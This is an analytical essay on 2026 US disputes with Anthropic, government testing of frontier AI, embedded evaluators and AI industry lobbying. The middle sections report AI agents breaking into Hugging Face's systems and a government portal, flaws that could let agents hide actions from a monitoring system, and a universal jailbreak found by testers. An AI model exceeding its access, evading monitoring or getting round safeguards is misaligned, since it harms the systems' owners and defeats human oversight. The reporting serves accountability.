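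The wording of the laws does not fully explain the disagreement, because the judges also differed about the Constitution, which is the same in both courts. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had lived with the two limits for two years, that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and that Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's hostility "through the press". The majority in Washington noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. It concluded that the contract dispute, not the advocacy, had led to the exclusion.

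Both conclusions may be partly right, because the judges were reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which the failed negotiation could explain by itself. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and an order to thousands of other companies to shun Anthropic, which are much harder to explain that way.

The courts also disagreed about how reliable Claude was. Katsas mentioned that it had refused government users' requests more than once. Lin examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and saw no sign of malice or even negligence. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem. The government still worried that Anthropic might secretly build restrictions into a future model before delivering it. Lin answered that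 the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to install it. The possibility was enough for the majority, and Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor for enforcing lawful terms that officials disliked. She had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

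The National Law Review gives examples that support her warning. Under the majority's reading, a software company might count as a supply-chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. So might any frontier developer, since all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have a way to threaten all its AI suppliers, including those that accepted its terms.

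Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

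### What the ban cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it in alarm. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By September, Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions.

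These figures come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in large ones. The judges in Washington were sceptical of its claim that it had suffered unusual stigma, and noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. But investors could have had many other reasons to value Anthropic highly. The government also pointed to the company's revenue growth between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because she had already suspended the measures challenged in her court by then.

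To judge the government's strength, it is important to distinguish those measures from the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military supply during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it throughout the litigation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government only had to win once. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. It might have struggled if every company that sold to the military had stopped doing business with it, but Hegseth had no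 legal power to order that.

The clash also hurt the government, which gave up, at least for military work, a model whose abilities Hegseth had praised. Some officials wanted to keep working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed with senior White House officials how they could work together. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos.

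Neither side gave way on the point that had caused the break. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept the two it considered essential, and it accepted losing the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon kept its rule and lost Claude. Neither could force the other to deal. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have tested whether the state could compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the state's terms.

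Anthropic lawfully turned down a contract term and asked judges for protection when officials punished it, which was not defiance of the state in any strong sense. It also had very little power to stop the Pentagon, since it could withhold only its next model and could not interfere with those already installed.

### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The two products share one underlying model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic thought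 officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

American customers lost access as well, because Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality to keep serving them, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*. An email address and a credit card don't establish a user's nationality. Checking location would not have been enough either, since US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States. Many businesses had also built the models into their own software, where a request might come from any of their employees or customers. Anthropic therefore switched off both models worldwide, while its other models remained available.

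The order thus led to a worldwide recall, although its wording was narrow. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

Anthropic obeyed but protested at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It said that competitors' publicly available models could do the same things that had alarmed the government. It argued that applying such a standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It also said that US officials and the UK AI Security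 Institute, the British government's testing body, had taken part in weeks of tests of Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

All of this is Anthropic's account, and a company that has just had to withdraw its best products has an incentive to play down the reason. Officials may have known more than they put in the letter. But if the government helped test the safeguards before the launch, it could have objected then, before hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

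Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so under a law with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. It objected to how officials had used their power, and called the order a misunderstanding that it was working to resolve.

The directive came ten days after an executive order of 2 June, and the Commerce Department terminated the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. A president uses executive orders to instruct federal agencies, and they can bind a private company only where the Constitution or a statute gives him that authority. Officials relied on export controls for the directive.

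When the directive ended, Anthropic could again offer both models to foreigners as well as Americans, but that alone does not show which side had given way. Officials may have made Anthropic accept changes it would otherwise have refused, in which case they gained something lasting from the 18-day shutdown. Or they may have decided that the danger was no greater than with other models, as Anthropic had claimed from the start, in which case they had mistakenly withdrawn a product worldwide.

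In either case, the Commerce Department prevailed at the time. Anthropic obeyed an order it thought wrong and stopped selling its best models, which hurt both the company and its customers. Because Anthropic complied despite disagreeing, the episode is evidence of control rather than willing cooperation. A lawsuit might not have helped it much. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after the complaint was filed, which was fast for a court but almost as long as the directive lasted.

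The Commerce Department may not be able to shut down models for everyone this way again. Its order had that effect only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig already advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls that would sort users this way. If developers adopt them, Americans would keep access under a similar order, and officials who wanted a model off the domestic market would need some other legal authority.

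OpenAI accepted a government-supervised release of its model GPT-5.6. This is weaker evidence of state power than Anthropic's compliance in June, because a company may welcome supervision as a way to share blame with officials if something goes wrong, or to reassure customers that the government has looked at the product. It may also accept supervision because it fears an order like Anthropic's.

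### Strength and improvisation

The events of 12 June are evidence that the US government can still command AI companies. An official sent a letter late in the afternoon, and one of the most valuable private companies in the world withdrew its leading products the same day, without a vote in Congress or the use of force. By comparison, the break-ups of Standard Oil and AT&T took decades. Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government would step in if AI frightened it also looks more plausible after June, although officials used an export rule and did not take over the company.

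The same events can also make the government look much less impressive. Trump and Hegseth announced penalties on social media before their officials had prepared the legal case. The government then abandoned its main technical argument in court and admitted that one of its orders had no legal basis. Michael was still negotiating with a company that his department had just declared a danger to national security, and within weeks other officials were discussing how to work with it. Judges struck down the broadest measures. The Commerce Department dropped its directive in less than three weeks.

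These facts show the government's poor judgement more than its weakness. Its most important lawful measure, the exclusion from Pentagon supply, had been upheld by a court and was still in force in November. The courts limited the government mostly by removing the penalties that reached far beyond its own purchases. It still had the power of a very large customer and could use export controls to interrupt a release.

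Erratic behaviour may even make officials more powerful in the short run, because a supplier that cannot predict what will provoke the next ban has good reason to avoid any quarrel. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. But companies governed this way will mostly learn not to offend the government. They would learn little about which models are dangerous, and might become less willing to tell officials about problems they have found.

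The companies also did not act together like the compact industry in Stigler's theory. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, but OpenAI took the Pentagon's business within hours. As long as several developers offer comparable models, the government can punish one and still have access to AI. Its position would be weaker if one company had a model that the armed forces could not match elsewhere, because ending its purchases would then hurt the military more than the supplier.

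In both conflicts officials made a product unavailable to some users, but neither the ban nor the directive gave them a say in how Anthropic trained its next model. The Pentagon, which had wanted to use Claude without limits, ended up without it. To steer a developer towards safer or more useful systems, officials would need to know what to ask for and whether they had received it. Lin concluded that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works, which the company could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. Officials who ban a model without understanding it are about as likely to ban a safe one as a dangerous one.

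## Can governments judge frontier AI without the companies' help?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US federal office for testing frontier models, had apparently tested Anthropic's newest model a few days before a Commerce Department order took it offline in June 2026. CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect, and nobody is legally required to listen to its specialists. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the order to a struggle for influence among cabinet members, White House aides, business leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

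To judge AI models itself, a government needs skilled staff, computing power, access to models before release, knowledge of how developers use them internally, and authority to act on what its testers find. In June, the American government had the skilled staff in one office and the authority to act in others.

### Staff, money and legal powers

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brings the year's total to about $15 million. By comparison, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, which donors may pay over several years.

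Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more at private companies. The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 a year in 2025. That June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive disputed this, and only a few star researchers would have received offers that large. Still, one such bonus would have paid for CAISI for ten years.

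The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which leaves out the loan, puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Like CAISI, the British institute cannot order a developer to do anything, but it works closely with the country's cyber security agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

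The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that both institutes lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order a model off the European market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked in other areas, such as research funding. The law mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American developer uses only internally.

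Computing power is probably the easiest shortage to fix. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, whereas a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Government testers therefore need far fewer chips than developers do. But outsiders often reach a model through the company's own servers, so the company can in principle see what they ask it.

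Much of the American weakness looks self-inflicted. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. More recently, officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

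Some critics fear that the White House will mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. That would be corrosive capture if the industry had asked for it, but OpenAI has publicly urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Transformer attributes the director's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Congress has been friendlier to CAISI. The House science committee unanimously backed a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, which would still be a small sum for the US government.

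### Why the company knows first

Officials would need more than money to find out what a developer is building. The company chooses which models to train, measures their abilities before anyone else does and can start using them internally without announcing it publicly. If it lets outsiders test a model, it usually decides when they get it, for how long and in what form.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and finds that it writes software much better than the previous one. By February the model is helping to build its successor, with access to many of the company's internal systems. In May the company decides to sell it, adds safeguards and gives a government institute two weeks to test it. The testers report in June that the safeguards mostly work. They may be right, but the model has been in use inside the company for months, perhaps without those safeguards, and its successor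 may be nearly finished. The testers could not have asked to see the model in January because they did not know it existed.

If a company with a safe model would gladly show it to officials, then officials could treat a refusal as a sign of a problem. This reasoning helps only when officials know the model exists.

The company can also change a model after outsiders have tested it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK institute examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. Within six hours, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own tests confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final version before the launch, so the public had only OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

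Private evaluators work under similar limits. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied two versions of the model and let METR read its unedited reasoning, more access than many outsiders get. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

### What the testers have found, and missed

Government testing has still produced useful results. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model could complete 90 per cent of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts but only 36 per cent of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institutes also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

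By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which makes a model's most dangerous capabilities easier to see. CAISI's testing agreements, including new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, are voluntary.

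The UK institute has a stronger public record than CAISI. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which works partly on classified questions and may report its findings privately, but the public cannot tell whether a tester that cannot publish is doing good work or any work at all.

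Public agencies have done much less to investigate what goes wrong inside the companies. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pre-release product tests might not have caught this, because the agents were not on sale. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, wrote the outside reports on the incident. Their investigators spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Governments can also be slow to learn of incidents that affect them directly, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent got into one of its government portals.

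Prosecutors can force a company to hand over evidence, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He has yet to prove this in court. The lawsuit could still reveal more about OpenAI's internal conduct than any voluntary test has, because a judge can order the company to produce its records.

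Even full access would not let governments judge a model completely, because its developers do not fully understand it either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings other than those tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Companies therefore know much more than governments about what their models have done, but have less of an advantage in predicting what the models will do next.

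### Making companies report

A legal duty to report would most directly address the problem of models that governments don't know about. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and to send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. A federal version could require companies to notify officials when they start using a much more capable model internally, so that officials would at least know what to ask about.

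A company can report only the problems it notices. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to examine the system that monitors its agents. They found several flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the system, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but the two nonprofits had not checked the repairs. The nonprofits gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary.

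### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices with roughly the same access as an employee. Later that month they and other technology companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to use independent auditors.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. It gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The researchers are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those removals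 were justified. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced arrangements with tighter limits. Six people from the nonprofit Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI will choose which employees they can interview. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that the evaluators may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. Another evaluator, Transluce, has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

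Thezvi thinks these projects are worthwhile but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the terms would make it easy to hide things. They have reason to resent the company, but they also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know what evaluators would need to see. Apollo did secure one valuable protection. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell where it was not allowed to look.

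The companies choose all these evaluators and can stop working with them. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would fund their own work. Funding themselves would remove one reason to be lenient, but a nonprofit that depends on access for its research may still hesitate to offend the company that grants it.

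Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that big banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined practice.

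Increasing the number of evaluators would be easier than changing their legal position. American national banks pay for their own supervision through fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, so industry funding does not by itself disqualify an inspector. But the regulator chooses the examiners, and a bank cannot dismiss them because it dislikes their questions. A draft bill by Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, would move AI slightly in this direction. It would have CAISI license private auditors and require each frontier developer to use one, although the developer could still ignore the auditor's advice.

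### Why less expert regulators can still set rules

Regulators can control an industry without knowing as much as the companies in it. Boeing's engineers know far more about a new airliner than officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) do, and the agency lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. But Boeing has to produce the evidence, and the airliner cannot carry passengers until FAA officials are satisfied and approve the design.

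Regulation that relies on a company's information can fail badly when the company holds some of it back. Boeing did not properly explain to the FAA how powerful it had made a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had known too little to prevent the crashes, but it then used its authority to ground the aircraft for 20 months and demand changes.

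Aircraft regulators also have better tests. A wing must withstand one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and anyone with the right equipment can check. Nobody has a comparable threshold for when an AI model becomes unsafe. A law that let developers release only models they had proved safe would therefore give officials wide discretion, which they might use as erratically as they did against Anthropic.

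Many useful rules do not need such a figure. Officials can require a company to protect its models from theft, keep records of what its agents do, report incidents and admit inspectors. An inspector does not have to be able to build a model to check whether the company has kept those records. So the comparison with banks and aircraft is right about what governments could do. But bank examiners and the FAA have powers of inspection and refusal that no American agency has specifically for frontier AI.

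### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Clayton has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, or until about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

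The Force has plenty of political influence. Its vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel director and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Their careers have been in law, investment and business, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, and Clayton is also a lawyer. They could hire or borrow technical staff, but the administration has not disclosed a budget for the Force. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

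Under its charter, the Force must prevent both overregulation and regulatory capture. It will also review how the government learns of security breaches and recommend improvements under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Those powers may be broad. In an October 2023 order, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about their largest training runs and share their safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. He could issue a similar one without Congress, though the companies might challenge it in court.

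## Does the AI industry's money decide AI policy?

AI companies pay lobbyists to argue with officials about particular rules. Their founders and investors pay for advertisements for or against candidates. A company can also publicly endorse a bill, which costs almost nothing but makes the bill easier for legislators to vote for. Legally required disclosures show roughly how much the companies spend on lobbying and, less clearly, how much they spend on elections. It is harder to tell whether policy would have been different without the money.

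### What lobbying costs

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying for July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each company's highest quarterly total so far, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.8 million, but a watchdog group put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law while the other two use the one in the lobbying law. Adding the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings spending through September to about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

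Older technology companies spend much more on lobbying. Meta spent nearly $6 million between April and June, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $5.3 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $41.8 million for 11 large companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. That is about four times what Congress gives CAISI for a full year. Six of the companies together paid 324 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress.

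Much of this money has little to do with frontier AI. Meta, for example, also lobbies on children's online safety, and Microsoft on taxes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. This figure is probably too high, because US filings list the subjects a lobbyist raised but do not divide the fee among them.

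Organisations estimate their own yearly lobbying costs in a European Union register. In October 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the entries and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. Meta declared the most, about €10 million. It spends roughly twice as much on lobbying in Washington, based on its rate in the spring of 2026. The European total covers hundreds of companies and the American total only 11, so comparing them does not show which capital the industry lobbies more heavily.

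### Whether lobbying works

Companies lobby hardest when a rule already threatens them, so heavy spenders may lose often even if lobbying works, and those that win might have won anyway. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists tried to get around this problem by taking a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington around 2000 and following each for four years. On about 60 per cent of the issues, policy did not change. The richer side won only slightly more often than it lost, partly because there was usually money on both sides, and partly because it is easier to defend existing policy than to change it.

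Lobbying can be profitable even when it has only a small effect on policy. In a 2016 study of energy legislation before Congress in 2007 and 2008, the economist Karam Kang estimated that lobbying barely changed a provision's chance of becoming law but returned more than 130 per cent on the money spent, because the provisions were worth so much to the companies.

Nvidia raised its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, or $6 million by Infobae's count. US export rules were then costing it an estimated $50 billion in sales to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The $4.9 million was about 0.01 per cent of those sales. The Trump administration relaxed the rules in December 2025, but Nvidia's chief executive had also spent months cultivating Trump in person, and the timing alone doesn't establish how much, if anything, the lobbyists contributed.

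Donations seem to buy attention more reliably than they buy policy. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The group told a random selection of offices that the visitors were campaign donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. The donors got a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5 per cent of the time, and the constituents 2.4 per cent. But when Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) compared companies that had donated to narrow winners with companies that had donated to narrow losers, they found no sign that backing a winner raised a company's share price.

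Fowler and his colleagues studied donations from corporate political action committees, which can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. Their result may not hold for a group that can spend $8 million on one race.

### The 2026 elections as a test

Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them. In 2026, two networks of super PACs and related nonprofits fought for opposite rules on AI.

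Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a single national framework for AI, which in the industry's usage largely means stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to reporting summarised by the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, led by two former members of Congress, wants AI companies to disclose more about safety and opposes overriding state laws. Anthropic had pledged it $20 million by February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Scripps News later found that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's nonprofit arm. Anthropic required that its gift not be spent on election work, but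 such a gift can free other money for that work.

Published totals for the two networks vary widely because they measure different things. CNBC (2026) reported that the networks had raised more than $200 million, which matches the sum of the $125 million claimed by Leading the Future and Public First's $80 million. newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* reports that Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised just over $75 million by October. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that a linked nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors, held about another $50 million in August.

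Spending totals are lower. CNBC counted at least $44 million spent on congressional candidates by the end of June. The Intercept later counted $50.7 million for all the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as relayed by HR NEWS. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* attributes about $27 million to Leading the Future, which would be part of The Intercept's total if both used the same filings. After the election, NDTV Profit reported higher totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. These probably include state races and advertising by the nonprofits, and the Public First figure comes from the group itself.

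Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 Public First backed. But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. Picking 48 such candidates at random and spending nothing on them would probably have produced at least as many wins. Most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays reporting by WIRED.

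The groups may have backed safe candidates mainly to have allies in Congress afterwards. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that this could at least get them meetings, but the new members will not necessarily vote as their backers hope. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main recipients of Leading the Future's money, has called for federal guardrails on AI. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

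### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state legislator, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on the safety of frontier models. He ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026, and the network spent about $8.2 million against him. He lost the Democratic primary in June by about four percentage points.

Public First spent about $13.2 million on Bores's side, so the side with more AI money lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg that spent $10 million. Leading the Future had paid to replace one supporter of the RAISE Act with another. Lasher had co-sponsored the law and also supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

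An ally of Bores told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Nobody can know how he would have done without the money on either side. The attacks may have been aimed less at Bores than at deterring other legislators from sponsoring AI bills. That effect would be hard to see, since a legislator who quietly drops an idea leaves no record. But Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who were behind two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, both won seats in Congress in November.

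Leading the Future also lost support because of the race. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### Why the money left the general election

Both networks spent little on the November general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million in the bank, while Public First had spent $1.1 million. Only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to the analysis cited by HR NEWS.

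The main exception was South Carolina, where Darline Graham was defending a Senate seat for the Republicans. The Republican arm of Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Some reports give about $2 million because they count only the Republican arm's spending. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First's co-founder called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Stan reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

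But so did many other Republicans. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. Graham might have lost by more without the money. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the groups' money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the count is weak evidence about AI groups alone.

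The industry's money could not overcome a hostile electorate in these elections, but that is weak evidence of what the same money might do in a year when fewer voters care.

### Quiet politics

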